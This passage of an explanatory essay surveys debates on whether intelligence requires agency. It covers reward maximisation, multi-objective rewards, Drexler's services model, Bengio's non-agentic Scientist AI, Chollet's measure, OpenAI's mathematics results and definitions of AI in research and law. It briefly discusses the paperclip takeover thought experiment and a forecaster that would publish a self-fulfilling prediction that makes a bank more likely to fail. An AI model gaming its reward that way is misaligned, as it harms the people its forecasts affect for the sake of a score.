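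Silver and colleagues claim that language would emerge from rewards that have nothing to do with language. This rules out a trivial reading of their thesis, in which agents produce grammatical sentences because they are rewarded for grammatical sentences. They also conjecture that agents learning by trial and error would acquire abilities such as language in practice, though they offer no guarantee about how much experience this would take.

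Lecture slides from McGill University describe the paper as a thought experiment, which is fair. TechTalks' *Building artificial intelligence* (2021) calls the thesis nearly meaningless and says it rests on repeated assertion instead of specific evidence. Glukhov (2022), in *Reward is not enough*, denies that reward maximisation explains knowledge, perception, language or most of the other abilities on the list.

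The argument depends heavily on the word "maximise". An agent that collected as many pebbles as possible might well found a company, but an ordinary collector could earn a decent reward by walking along a beach. The squirrel lives in the same world as people and, on this account, acts to maximise its reward, yet it has never learned to speak or built a machine for harvesting nuts. Silver and colleagues could reply that a squirrel's brain has limited capacity, since they say that every agent's does. But then a simple reward and a rich environment don't determine how intelligent an agent becomes, and its own machinery may matter just as much.

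They also argue that prediction alone cannot be enough, because it gives no principle for choosing actions. The conclusion follows if intelligence means achieving goals, but it will not persuade anyone who already counts a good predictor as intelligent.

### One number or several

In *Scalar reward is not enough*, Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) accept that agents maximise rewards but deny that a single number is enough. They want agents to receive a reward for each objective and keep these rewards separate.

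Part of their case is mathematical. Suppose a taxi has three routes. Route A scores 10 for speed and 0 for safety, B scores 0 for speed and 10 for safety, and C scores 4 for each. A passenger who wants a tolerable level of both would choose C. If the scores are added with a weight of w on speed and 1 − w on safety, A gets 10w, B gets 10(1 − w) and C always gets 4. Whatever w is, A or B gets at least 5, so C never has the highest total.

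This is a good argument against weighted sums, but there are other ways to produce a single number. A designer could reward each trip with the lower of its two scores, which gives C a reward of 4 and the other routes 0. Vamplew and colleagues give a stricter example, in which even the smallest gain in safety outweighs any gain in speed. Such a ranking violates the continuity axiom, so in general no single number can represent it.

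Their point about changing goals is more practical. If the hospital starts to care more about wear on its scanner than about the number of scans, an agent that has seen only the combined reward has to learn again, while one that kept separate records of scans and wear could work out a new policy almost at once.

Vamplew and colleagues also appeal to biology. Evolution selects for reproductive success, but animals respond to hunger, thirst, pain and social contact. Dopamine seems to signal the difference between expected and actual reward rather than a running total of reward. One brain region may put different rewards on something like a common scale, but their relative values change, so a hungry animal values food more. The blog post *Reward Is Not Enough* adds that parts of the brain such as the amygdala seem to have their own training signals.

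This is evidence against a literal reward meter in the brain. It is weaker evidence against the claim that behaviour "can be understood" as maximising reward, because the state can include hunger and a single reward can depend on it. Silver and colleagues also allow agents to learn from additional signals. But if every arrangement of drives counts as maximising some reward, no observation of an animal's drives can count against the thesis, which therefore explains less.

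The two sides agree on several abilities. Vamplew and colleagues concede that a single reward is enough for learning, knowledge, imitation and the development of language, but not for all the subtleties of human conversation. Their example is trying to persuade a friend without losing the friend's trust. A far-sighted agent with a single reward would also have reason to preserve that trust, since it would need the friend again. Vamplew and colleagues also accept that such an agent could in theory develop several internal objectives, but they think it more practical for engineers to build them in.

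Their last objection is about safety. The pebble collector closely resembles a well-known thought experiment about a superintelligent machine that enslaves humanity and uses up every available resource to make paperclips. They argue that separate objectives would make it easier to see what a system was trading off and to correct it. This is a reason not to build the pebble collector, but it doesn't count against the thesis that a simple reward could produce intelligence, since the paperclip story is frightening only if that thesis is true.

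### Environments without agents

*Reward is enough* says very little about what an agent is like inside. Silver and colleagues explain that they are concerned with the problem the agent must solve. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024) argues that the whole field focuses on modelling environments rather than agents. It finds that the Markov decision process is an obvious choice for a standard mathematical model of an environment, but that there is no standard model of an agent. Q-learning, for example, is one method an agent might use rather than a general model of agents.

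Because of this neglect, researchers struggle even to define the difference between "model-based" agents, which predict the results of their actions, and "model-free" agents, which don't. They do know that every Markov decision process has an optimal policy, and how to compute it. But the field's mathematics mostly doesn't cover general questions about agents, such as where an agent ends and its environment begins, or how limited resources affect it.

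Abel and his two co-authors call this emphasis on environments the first dogma. The second is to treat learning as the search for a solution, after which the agent can stop. That suits a board game, but a system in a changing world has to keep adapting. The third is the reward hypothesis, though they admit that "dogma" is unfair to an idea that Sutton openly offered as a hypothesis and that led to many of the field's best results. They would keep rewards but allow other ways to describe goals.

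The field studies agents but has no agreed model of one. The agent definition encourages this because it makes results the measure of an agent, so a theorist needs to describe the task and the scoring carefully but can leave the agent's inner workings unspecified. Bounded optimality is an exception, since the best program depends on the machine that runs it. *Three Dogmas* lists Russell and Subramanian's work among the foundations for a better theory.

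Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan criticize reinforcement learning but consider it a good candidate for a complete science of intelligent agents. They cite Russell and Norvig to support the view that AI is ultimately about such agents, and they want the field to take the agent definition more seriously.

### The era of experience

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), David Silver, who led *Reward is enough*, and Sutton turn from what intelligence is to how to build more of it. They describe the preceding years as an era of human data, in which language models became remarkably general by learning from human writing and from experts' examples and preferences. They predict that a new generation of agents will reach superhuman ability by learning mainly from their own experience. TechTalks' *Are we at the cusp of a new era for artificial intelligence?* (2025) summarises their argument that progress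 relying only on human data is slowing. Amii's *The Era of Experience & The Age of Design* (2025) presents a talk in which Sutton argued for systems that learn through their own interactions and observations.

*Reward is enough* had already given a reason to expect that learning from recorded data would reach a limit, however fast current progress is. For example, recordings of squirrels collecting nuts are unlikely to show how to build a nut harvester. Silver and his colleagues thought that a system may generalise beyond its data, but always imperfectly in a complex world, whereas an agent that can act can test its ideas and look for the information it lacks.

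How far this proposal can go depends on where the rewards come from. Crouse (2025), in *Is 'The Era of Experience' Upon Us?*, links it to AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system for proving mathematical statements. A computer can check a formal proof, so the system can learn from its own attempts without a person marking each one. Few goals can be checked so reliably. However many forks a kitchen robot drops, someone still has to decide how much each drop should lower its reward.

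Sutton is one researcher who clearly both defines intelligence in terms of agents and recommends building them. But the 2025 argument is based on the limits of human data, and an engineer could accept it without having a view on how to define intelligence.

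## Can a system be intelligent without being an agent?

Language models from what Silver and Sutton call the "era of human data" gained their abilities largely by predicting text. Whether a pure predictor can be intelligent without being an agent depends partly on what it can do and partly on whether producing an output counts as an action.

### Broad ability from predicting text

A language model starts its training by going through documents one word at a time and giving a probability to every word that could come next. (Strictly, it works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words.) Training adjusts the model to reduce its loss:

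loss = −Σ log₂ P(wₜ | w₁ … wₜ₋₁)

Here wₜ is the word that actually comes next, and the sum runs over the whole text. A word the model gave a probability of 1/2 adds 1 bit to the loss, and a word it gave a probability of 1/8 adds 3 bits.

The training loss measures only how accurately a language model predicts text, but accurate prediction requires many other abilities. Predicting what follows "347 × 12 =" is easier for a system that can multiply, and predicting the last line of a medical case report is easier for one that can diagnose. OpenAI's GPT-3 (2020) learned only by predicting text, yet it could translate, answer general-knowledge questions and do simple arithmetic after a few examples. *Is the 'Agent' Paradigm a Limiting Framework for Next-Generation Intelligent Systems?* (Gardner and Baulin, 2025) attributes the performance of language models largely to implicit models of the world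 that they learn by predicting text.

A student who has learned chemistry entirely from books depends on other people's experiments, and nobody would call the student unintelligent for that. It is therefore a weak defense of the agent definition to say that text predictors rely on agents who ran the experiments and examined the patients. A better defense is that developers now follow text prediction with reinforcement learning, so the strongest current models are not pure predictors. GPT-3 is clearer evidence that prediction alone can produce broad ability, but it was far less capable than the models of 2026.

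### Services and a scientist that only explains

*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) describes advanced AI as a growing collection of services, such as translation, speech recognition and engineering design. On this account, general intelligence belongs to the whole collection, which can develop new services as people need them. Agents are one kind of product the collection might supply, and progress in AI does not depend on them.

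Drexler's main example is translation, a bounded task that starts with one text and ends with another. An excellent translator might need to know a lot about psychology, history and chemistry, but a system optimised for quality and efficiency would use that knowledge only to translate. Drexler concludes that even superhuman knowledge of the world need not lead to strategic behaviour, and that modelling the translator as an agent with preferences about the world's future is of little use.

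Even a system made of agents need not maximise any utility function. Suppose three route planners vote on where a taxi should go. The first ranks the routes A, B, C, the second B, C, A and the third C, A, B. A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by two votes to one. The taxi's preferences therefore violate the transitivity axiom, although each planner's are coherent. This supports Drexler's point that intelligent systems need not be rational agents as a whole, but a taxi with these preferences could keep switching routes forever.

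The whole collection of services might still be an agent. Its tasks, according to Drexler, include interpreting requests, testing systems, monitoring them in use, assessing feedback and upgrading them. Together these services observe results and act on them, even if none does so alone. People would still choose the goals, so the arrangement resembles Poole and Mackworth's combination of an expert system and the human who carries out its advice. Drexler also accepts that people will want some systems that plan and act in the world.

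Yoshua Bengio and colleagues propose a non-agentic alternative in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). Their "Scientist AI" would have one part that generates theories to explain observations and another that uses these theories to answer questions. Both parts would use explicit probabilities. The system would explain the world without pursuing goals in it, and the researchers expect it to be much safer than superintelligent agents.

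A doctor could ask a Scientist AI how likely a patient is to recover with a CT scan and without one. Hospital records alone might give the wrong answer, because doctors order more scans for patients who look ill, so scanned patients may do worse than others even if the scans help. The system would need a theory of what causes what. The doctor could use good answers to decide whether to order the scan, but a short program could also compare the two probabilities and order the scan if it made recovery more likely, and that program and the Scientist AI together would be an agent.

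AIXI combines a predictor with a search for the best action. Without the search, the predictor could still forecast the consequences of any proposed action extremely well. It would be strange to say that removing the search had removed the system's intelligence. This is a good reason to think that intelligence can exist without agency, although the predictor alone would fail any task that required it to choose an action.

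### Treating a predictor as an agent

The reply from the other side is that a predictor does act, because its forecasts are its actions. This fits easily into the mathematics of agents. At step t the X-ray labeller receives an observation oₜ, which is an image, and outputs a forecast qₜ, the probability that the patient has cancer. The true answer yₜ is 1 for cancer and 0 for no cancer, and the labeller learns it before the next image. We can then set:

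- Action: aₜ = qₜ
- Reward: rₜ = 1 − (qₜ − yₜ)²
- Observations: P(oₜ₊₁ | o₁a₁ … oₜaₜ) = P(oₜ₊₁ | o₁ … oₜ)

The last line means that the forecasts make no difference to what the labeller sees next. (They make no difference to who has cancer either.)

Let p be the probability of cancer given everything the labeller has seen. The expected reward for a forecast q is

p × (1 − (q − 1)²) + (1 − p) × (1 − q²) = 1 − p(1 − p) − (q − p)²

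Only the last term depends on q, and it is smallest when q = p, so the labeller scores highest on average by forecasting the correct probability. If p is 4.9 per cent, as in the earlier example of flagged X-rays, that forecast scores 0.953 on average. Always answering "no cancer" scores 0.951, and always forecasting 50 per cent scores 0.750.

The labeller now has a policy, a goal and a performance measure. Universal intelligence already covers environments of this kind, provided the rewards are scaled so their total cannot exceed 1. By this standard, no predictor is a counterexample to the agent definition, because predicting well is one way of achieving a goal.

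But in this example, no forecast affects a later observation, so the agent can maximise its total reward by maximising each reward separately. It never has to give up a reward now for a bigger one later, as the hospital did when it serviced its worn scanner. It also never benefits from taking an action to gain information, like ordering a CT scan. It fits the mathematical definition of an agent, but it has no need for planning or exploration, which are most of what makes agents interesting.

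The third condition holds exactly when a model learns from old documents, since its predictions can't change them. It may fail once people read the forecasts. Suppose that publishing a 50 per cent chance of a bank failing leads just enough customers to withdraw their money to make the real chance 50 per cent, while publishing a 90 per cent chance makes it 90. Both forecasts are correct, but the first has an expected reward of 1 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75 and the second 1 − 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.91. A system that chose forecasts to maximise this reward would therefore publish the second, even though doing so makes the bank more likely to fail. A predictor trained only on past data has had no chance to learn to do this.

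Language models are also no longer in the passive setting once they write more than one word, because each word becomes part of the input for the next. A model that writes out its reasoning therefore has some influence over its own later observations, even if it has no tools and nobody replies.

### Thermostats, soap bubbles and degrees of agency

If every output counts as an action, then a thermostat is an agent too. Gardner and Baulin note that some formal definitions may even include soap bubbles. The statement "every intelligent system is an agent" would then be true but barely informative, because so many things would count as agents.

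This objection is weaker than it first appears. The agent definition of intelligence can include thermostats and still give them a very low score, because they fail in almost every environment. But the objection does show that the definition is too broad to imply that an intelligent system must plan, persist over time or interact with the world.

Other researchers use a narrower definition of an agent. Bent (2025), in *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition*, sets three minimum requirements:

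- The system's actions have a measurable and lasting effect on its environment.
- It pursues goals through plans with several steps, and can adapt these goals to the environment.
- It keeps a record of the state of its environment from one interaction to the next.

Bent then grades the systems that qualify on how they interact with their environment, how they learn, how autonomous they are, how complex their goals are and how coherently they behave over time. Thermostats don't qualify because they have a fixed target and no plans. Basic chatbots don't qualify either, and nor would the X-ray labeller. This makes "agent" a useful word again, but it requires giving up the claim that every predictor is an agent. Bent grades agency, not intelligence, so a system could fail all three requirements and still be highly intelligent in some other sense.

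Wilson, Albarracin and colleagues (2026), in *Active Inference*, use a measure called empowerment, which is the greatest amount of information that an agent's actions can carry about what it expects to observe:

empowerment = max I(A; O)

Here A is the action, O is the resulting observation, I is the information each gives about the other, and the maximum is over all ways of choosing actions. An agent with eight actions has an empowerment of 3 bits if each action leads to a different observation, and zero if they all lead to the same one. Wilson and colleagues vary an agent's model of a T-shaped maze and find that empowerment separates designs with zero, intermediate and high agency.

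The labeller has zero empowerment, however accurate it becomes, because its forecasts never affect what it sees. A thermostat can have about 1 bit if turning the heating on or off reliably decides whether the next reading is warmer or colder. A thermostat can therefore have more empowerment than the world's best weather forecaster, which makes sense if empowerment measures control but not if it measures intelligence. Wilson and colleagues would not call the thermostat an agent on that basis alone, since they also require its actions to follow from beliefs and desires in a way that an observer can explain. Agency comes in degrees, as the reply to the thermostat objection holds, but a system with more agency isn't necessarily more intelligent.

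Gardner and Baulin's deeper objection is that researchers modelled the concept of an agent on human beings. Drexler agrees, on the grounds that the utility-maximising agent began as an idealised human decision-maker. Gardner and Baulin argue that words such as "belief" and "planning" add nothing to the mathematics of a neural network, and that language models present an "agentic facade". These words may still help someone predict the network's output, even though they don't help anyone calculate it. Dennett found the same with a chess computer, whose circuits can also be described without the word "want".

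The complaint about human bias is also hard to reconcile with the one about soap bubbles, because a definition that covers soap bubbles is hardly modelled too closely on people. Gardner and Baulin could reply that the two complaints apply to different definitions, since some researchers require beliefs and intentions while others require only inputs and outputs.

As an alternative to agents, Gardner and Baulin recommend studying how intelligence arises in whole systems, such as ant colonies, shoals of fish and materials that compute through their physical properties. An ant colony can find the best route to food without any single ant knowing it, which is good evidence that intelligent behaviour can come from a group whose members are quite limited. But finding food is still a goal, so one could score the colony by the same standard as any other agent. Gardner and Baulin admit that it is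 hard to say where such a system ends or how to measure what emerges from it, so their criticism that the agent concept is vague also applies to their own proposal. They also warn against abandoning agent designs before anyone has thoroughly tested a replacement.

### Definitions that do not start from action

François Chollet, in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. Skill alone is not enough, because developers can buy it with built-in knowledge or huge amounts of training data. Leaving out some weights and averages, each task contributes

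generalisation difficulty / (priors + experience)

to a system's score. Generalisation difficulty is how far the task goes beyond what the system has already met, priors are the relevant knowledge it starts with, and experience is what it learns from along the way. Chollet measures all of these with the mathematics of program length that Legg and Hutter also use.

Suppose, using made-up numbers, that two systems with priors of 2 reach the same skill at a task with a difficulty of 12. One needs 4 units of experience, so it scores 12 / (2 + 4) = 2. The other needs 22, so it scores 12 / (2 + 22) = 0.5. An observer who saw only the finished systems would find them equally good at the task. The textbook's imaginary chess player with a table of every move would be unbeatable, but Chollet would credit its intelligence to whoever made the table.

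Chollet's original test, ARC, requires almost no action, so a predictor can take it. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. Chollet's definition of intelligence still depends on goals, because it relies on tasks with scores. It also takes into account how much help and practice a system needed to achieve those goals, which Legg and Hutter's definition doesn't measure directly.

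*A Definition of AGI* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, starts from a theory of human mental abilities instead. They divide general intelligence into ten equally weighted areas: general knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics, on-the-spot reasoning, working memory, storing long-term memories, retrieving them, visual processing, auditory processing and speed. A system has general intelligence if it matches a well-educated adult across all ten. GPT-4 scored 27 per cent and GPT-5 a little under 60 per cent. Both had serious gaps, especially in storing long-term memories.

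None of the ten areas is the pursuit of goals, and a system can pass many of the tests by answering questions. But on-the-spot reasoning includes planning and working out a hidden sorting rule from feedback on one's own attempts, so some of the tests require a little interaction. Weighting the areas equally is as much a human choice as Legg and Hutter's choice of reference machine. Because the list of abilities comes from studies of people, the charge of anthropocentrism applies more to this definition than to universal intelligence.

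ARC-AGI-3, a later version of Chollet's test, relies much more on action, and a system that could not act could not take it. The test consists of small games without instructions. The player has to experiment to find out what the controls do and what counts as winning, and the score depends on how many actions the player takes compared with people.

Chollet's definition can stay the same, because every move in a game gives the player more experience, so counting moves is a natural way to measure how efficiently it learns. The older puzzles supply the examples, whereas the games test whether a player can find informative ones for itself. If exploration is part of intelligence, a pure predictor lacks that part, but it may still be very good at working out a rule from examples that someone else has chosen.

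### What AI mathematics shows

Mathematical proof is a good test case for intelligence without agency because it requires difficult thinking but no contact with the outside world. In September 2026 OpenAI published a proof that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can produce infinite speeds even when the outside force on the fluid is smooth. TechSpot's *OpenAI claims 10,000 of its AI agents solved one of mathematics' hardest* (2026) reports that the work took 88 hours. If all 10,000 agents ran throughout, they worked a total of 880,000 hours, or about 100 years.

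The result shows that a large group of agents can solve one of the most famous problems in mathematics, but not that they had to work as a group. If each agent had worked alone with only a 1 in 10,000 chance of finding the proof, the chance that at least one would succeed would have been about 63 per cent. Testing whether cooperation helped would require using the same computing power on separate attempts. It is also uncertain how much of the method the agents found themselves. In *Why would you ruin your career?* (Live Science, 2026), the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up the approach after hearing about unpublished work, which OpenAI denies having seen.

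OpenAI's next big release, in October, contained 722 papers on 372 open problems. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *New Math from OpenAI* (2026) that the company had given a model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt. Each prompt usually went to a single agent, according to *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026). In *On mass-produced math* (2026), Leech, Fraser and Grietzer estimate that each result took an average of three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro computing. The model fully solved 63 per cent of the 372 problems and proved special cases of another 27 per cent.

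From the outside, this looks like one of Drexler's services, with a problem going in and a proof coming out. The model did not need a large organisation of agents, a long-term goal or any power over the physical world. Solving open problems in mathematics clearly takes intelligence, so the October results are strong evidence that a system can be intelligent while doing very little that affects anything beyond its own output. (One of the most important results, about where the Riemann zeta function can be zero, is weaker evidence, because OpenAI did not use its standard procedure for it.)

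They are not evidence that the model worked without an agent architecture. A single prompt can start a long process, and in three hours a model could try an approach, find a mistake and begin again. It would then be observing the results of its own actions, with its notes as the environment. Marcus (2026) complains in *Brief remark on OpenAI's giant math drop* that OpenAI has not revealed whether the model wrote its proofs in one attempt or several. Leech and colleagues found prompts and summaries of the model's attempts for only ten of the proofs.

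Comparing the two releases also doesn't settle whether many agents are better than one, because the problems were different and the models may have been too. Mathematics is also unusually well suited to a system that cannot investigate the world. A mathematician can in principle derive a proof from the axioms alone, while a doctor who needs to know a patient's blood count has to order a test.

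## How widely did AI researchers share the agent definition?

Russell and Norvig's textbook brought the agent definition to many classrooms, but students may not have kept it once they became researchers. Publication counts and surveys give some idea of how far it spread, though most measure something slightly different.

### Counting papers about agents

In *Semantic Web And Software Agents*, Pitkäranta and Hyvönen (2025) searched Google Scholar for the phrase "software agents", which usually means programs that carry out tasks on a user's behalf.

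| Years | Results |
|---|---|
| 1970–74 | 7 |
| 1985–89 | 39 |
| 1990–94 | 463 |
| 1995–99 | 6,320 |
| 2000–04 | 15,700 |
| 2005–09 | 16,700 |
| 2020–24 | 13,700 |

The number rose twelvefold in the early 1990s, before the textbook appeared, and almost fourteenfold in the late 1990s, just after it appeared. The textbook therefore cannot have started the trend. Pitkäranta and Hyvönen attribute much of the growth to the web, which created demand for programs that could search and filter information.

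Part of the rise may only be a change of label. Pitkäranta and Hyvönen report Ora Lassila's suggestion that AI had such a bad name in the early 2000s that researchers called their work something else, such as "software agents". Lassila helped to launch the Semantic Web, a plan to make web pages readable by machines.

The counts are also rough, because Google Scholar covers some fields and languages better than others, includes duplicates and picks up papers that mention a phrase only in passing. They depend heavily on the wording of the search too. Pitkäranta and Hyvönen report 5.94 million results for software agents in a search without date limits, about 70 times the total for all their five-year periods together. Presumably that search also caught papers in which the two words appear separately.

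In *From Multi-Agent Systems and the Semantic Web to Agentic AI*, Petrova, Puzikov and colleagues (2025) used OpenAlex, a database of scholarly works, to find how many computer-science works per 100,000 matched certain phrases. They updated the figures in May 2026. A share is more informative than a raw count, because raw counts rise when researchers publish more of everything.

| Search phrase | Period | Works per 100,000 |
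|---|---|---|
| "Agent communication language", or the main standard for one | 2003 (peak) | 43.6 |
| "Semantic web service" | 2008 (peak) | 142.5 |
| "Agentic AI" | 2025 | 272.7 |
| "Agentic AI" | January–May 2026 | 806.6 |

By these figures, one work in about 2,300 mentioned agent communication languages at their peak, and one in 124 mentioned agentic AI in early 2026. But both phrases are narrow. An agent communication language is a format for messages between agents, and most papers about agents would have no reason to mention one. "Agentic AI" came into wide use only in late 2023, so searching for it misses earlier work on the same kind of system. OpenAlex also lacks many conference papers from before 2002, so the shares for the 1990s are unreliable.

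Even a perfect count of the word would not measure how many people accept the definition. A paper on software agents may have nothing to do with the nature of intelligence, while a paper on Markov decision processes may take the agent definition for granted without using these phrases. The figures do show that agents became a substantial research topic in the second half of the 1990s and a much larger one after 2023. They remained a specialism for a long time in between. Pitkäranta and Hyvönen looked at 16 published timelines of AI's booms and slumps, and none lists software agents as a boom. The standard classification of computing research lists intelligent agents as a minor subcategory of AI.

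### A map of the debate about agents

Gardner and Baulin tried to measure the standing of the agent idea with a network of 98 concepts, such as "reinforcement learning" and "world models". They drew a link between two concepts wherever the literature they had reviewed made an explicit connection, and then ranked the concepts by PageRank, a method that Google developed for web pages. In its usual form, the rank r of concept i is

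r(i) = (1 − d) / N + d × Σ r(j) / L(j)

Here N is the number of concepts, the sum runs over every concept j that links to i, L(j) is the number of links from j, and d is a constant, usually 0.85. A concept ranks highly if other highly ranked concepts link to it.

Agents based on language models were at the centre of the network. The complaint that researchers define AI too much in human terms also ranked highly. Gardner and Baulin conclude that such critiques are now more influential than the agent concept, and that the agent paradigm is in a "structural crisis".

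The network doesn't support such a strong conclusion. PageRank counts a link from a critic the same as a link from a supporter, so an idea can rank highly because many people use it, because many people attack it, or both. The concepts also come from a literature review for a paper that questions the agent paradigm, which will naturally turn up many critics. And a type of agent is at the centre of the network, which would be odd if the critiques had overtaken the agent idea.

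Gardner and Baulin also report that the average influence of every category of concept has fallen since 2015, which they attribute to the field becoming broader. But the ranks in a PageRank network add up to 1, so the average has to fall as concepts are added. It is 0.05 with 20 concepts and about 0.01 with 98. Only the comparison between categories is informative, and the critiques were already near the top before 2015. The network is a reasonable map of one argument about agents, but testing what most researchers believe would require a random sample of papers.

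### Asking researchers directly

Krafft, Young and colleagues (2019), in *Defining AI in Policy versus Practice*, surveyed AI researchers twice that year, mostly through mailing lists. The first survey invited its 98 respondents to write their own definition of AI, but only 18 did. Two members of the team sorted these definitions into Russell and Norvig's grid, which separates thinking from acting and human standards from ideal ones. They agreed at first on 56 per cent of the definitions and settled the rest by discussion, finally judging that 72 per cent used an ideal standard.

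That is 13 of the 18 people who volunteered a definition. People who volunteer a definition are unlikely to be a random sample of AI researchers, and even if these 18 had been, the true figure could plausibly have been anywhere from about 49 to 88 per cent. The second survey is better evidence because it asked all 86 participants to choose. Given one example definition of each type, 65 per cent preferred one with an ideal standard. When Krafft and colleagues asked which type of definition mattered most, 66 per cent chose an ideal type.

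These figures combine ideal thinking with ideal acting, and only ideal acting corresponds to the agent definition. Krafft and colleagues give Google's "AI is computer programming that learns and adapts" as an example of ideal thinking. Their example of ideal acting is the European Commission's definition, in which a system analyses its environment and takes actions to achieve specific goals. Someone could easily accept the first definition without the second, so support for the agent definition in this sample was at most about two-thirds and probably much lower.

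The first survey also asked whether particular technologies rely on AI. Of the researchers, 93 per cent agreed at least somewhat that Apple's voice assistant Siri does. The figure was 80 per cent for automated number-plate readers, 74 per cent for software that compares a suspect's photograph with police photographs, and only 60 per cent for the Roomba, a robot vacuum cleaner. Yet the Roomba is a real version of the textbook's cleaning robot, observing and acting in a loop, while a number-plate reader just produces a label. The researchers clearly didn't require a system to act in a loop to call it AI, though they may simply have thought the Roomba too crude to count.

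*That's AI?* (Sweeney, 2003) reports an older count of 996 works on AI, which Sweeney took from the references in Russell and Norvig's own textbook, as Krafft and colleagues explain. Sweeney found that 987 of the works aimed at ideal mathematical behaviour, while only 27 were directly consistent with the popular expectation of machines that behave like people. (Some works must have counted as both.) The almost complete agreement therefore shows what two advocates of rational agents chose to cite. This count, too, combines thinking with acting.

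Other surveys collected definitions without sampling researchers. Lewis's *Research survey "Defining (machine) Intelligence"* invited anyone interested to take part and asked readers to pass the invitation on. Samuel's *Defining Artificial Intelligence!* (2026) describes a project to gather definitions from more than 100 scholars and practitioners, because AI still lacks common definitions. No one seems to have surveyed a representative sample of AI researchers about the agent definition on its own.

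### Arguments over working definitions

Pei Wang, a computer scientist at Temple University, thinks the lack of agreement does real harm. *On Defining Artificial Intelligence* (Wang, 2019) distinguishes a dictionary definition, which describes how people use a word, from a working definition, which sets a goal for research. By the dictionary definition, AI is whatever AI researchers do. A working definition guides design decisions, so two teams with different working definitions may not agree on what counts as progress.

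Wang sorts working definitions by the way in which a machine should resemble a human mind:

- Structure: it works like a brain on the inside.
- Behaviour: it acts like a person.
- Capability: it solves problems that people need intelligence to solve.
- Function: it can do such things as search, reason, learn and perceive.
- Principle: a general rule, such as rationality, governs everything it does.

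Wang puts rational agents under principle, citing both Russell and Hutter, and reports that many researchers doubt whether any single principle can explain intelligence. However, Wang puts most AI textbooks, including Russell and Norvig's, under function because they have separate chapters on searching, reasoning, learning and so on. This fits Russell and Norvig's intent better than it might seem, since they present each function as something an agent needs. But a student specialising in vision could learn the methods from one chapter and forget about the agent.

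The idea that intelligence involves goals was common well before 1995. In passages that Wang quotes, Newell and Simon wrote in 1976 of behaviour suited to "the ends of the system", and McCarthy wrote in 1988 that AI is concerned with methods of achieving goals. Marvin Minsky, another founder of the field, preferred "the ability to solve hard problems". Wang considers these ideas too vague to have given AI a common objective, but they suggest that many researchers would have found the agent definition natural without learning it from a textbook.

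Wang's own definition of intelligence is "adaptation with insufficient knowledge and resources". The *Journal of Artificial General Intelligence* published his article and replies that disagreed in several ways. *Defining Artificial Intelligence* describes Wang's definition as "agent-centric" and recommends giving slightly more weight to success at tasks. Stone (2020), in *A Broader, More Inclusive Definition of AI*, takes it as a working definition tied to one research project and calls for a wider one. William Rapaport's *What is Artificial Intelligence?* (2020, not Poole and Mackworth's work of the same name) objects that Wang has defined intelligence, not AI. People who write replies about definitions are probably more inclined to disagree than most, but 25 years after the textbook appeared, these writers were not treating the agent definition as settled.

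Recent definitions of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly the breadth of a human mind, are just as varied. *The Start Button Problem* (2025) reviews a selection and finds two recurring requirements, generality and agency. *Pathways to AGI* (2026) finds that researchers' definitions repeatedly emphasise learning, adaptation and action under constraint. But *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* (2026) divides AGI definitions into four families, based on the tasks a system can do, the tasks it can learn, a list of abilities or a single underlying mechanism. An agent appears only as one possible mechanism. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) lists the independent pursuit of goals alongside definitions based on whether a machine can do most human jobs, regardless of whether it has goals of its own.

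### Machine learning without agents

Many researchers of the 2010s learned their subject from machine-learning textbooks, which have less use for agents. Tom Mitchell's *Machine Learning* (1997) defines learning as improvement with experience at some class of tasks, according to some performance measure. Ian Goodfellow, Yoshua Bengio and Aaron Courville use the same definition in *Deep Learning* (2016). Christopher Bishop's *Pattern Recognition and Machine Learning* (2006) starts with the problem of drawing a curve through some data points. The program chooses the numbers w that minimise the error

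E(w) = ½ Σ (y(xₙ, w) − tₙ)²

where y(xₙ, w) is the height of the curve at the point xₙ and tₙ is the height that the data give. Nothing the program does can affect which point comes next.

Bishop also discusses a program that estimates the probability of cancer from an X-ray. A separate step then turns that probability into a decision. Bishop remarks that this second step is usually very simple once the probability has been estimated. For Russell and Norvig, by contrast, the purpose is to choose an action, and the estimate is only a means to it.

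The two traditions are compatible, since an estimate can count as an action and Mitchell's performance measure serves the same purpose as Russell and Norvig's. But machine-learning researchers don't need to think of their programs as agents. Wang notes that the field usually takes "learning" to mean running an algorithm that produces a model, and researchers can do that without asking what the model is for.

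In the 2010s, most of the field worked by fitting models to data, and this was the default idea for researchers who trained image classifiers. The best-known advances in recognising images and speech came from supervised learning, in which the training data include the right answers. Reinforcement learning also had famous successes, especially in games, but it was the smaller branch.

### The definition in law and policy

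Outside research, people more often defined AI by comparing machines with humans than by using the agent definition. Krafft and colleagues examined 40 policy documents on AI from 2017 to 2019, written by governments, companies and campaign groups. Fifteen of them did not define AI. Of the definitions in the others, 57 per cent compared machines with human thought or behaviour.

The most influential definition of the period was a different one, published in 2019 by the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. It defines an AI system as a machine-based system that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions for a given set of human-defined objectives. Krafft and colleagues recommend it to policymakers and find that it fits well with Russell and Norvig's account.

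| | Textbook's rational agent | European Commission's definition | OECD's 2019 definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | Percepts from the environment | Analysis of the environment | Not mentioned |
| Output | Actions | Actions | Predictions, recommendations or decisions that influence an environment |
| Aim | A performance measure | Specific goals | Objectives that people define |
| Must it choose well? | Yes | No | No |

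The last row shows the main difference. A diagnostic system that kept ordering useless tests would be a poor rational agent, but regulators would still want the law to cover it. A legal definition has to specify which machines a rule covers, so lawmakers can use the idea of an agent without making any claim about intelligence. The OECD's definition also counts predictions as outputs, so it covers both the X-ray labeller and a system that orders scans.

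The OECD revised its definition of an AI system in 2023, and the European Union's AI Act of 2024 uses a very similar one. Under the new wording, an AI system infers from its input how to generate outputs, its objectives can be implicit, and its outputs can include content such as text. The addition of input brings the definition closer to the textbook's loop of percepts and actions, and the addition of content makes it fit language models that only write.

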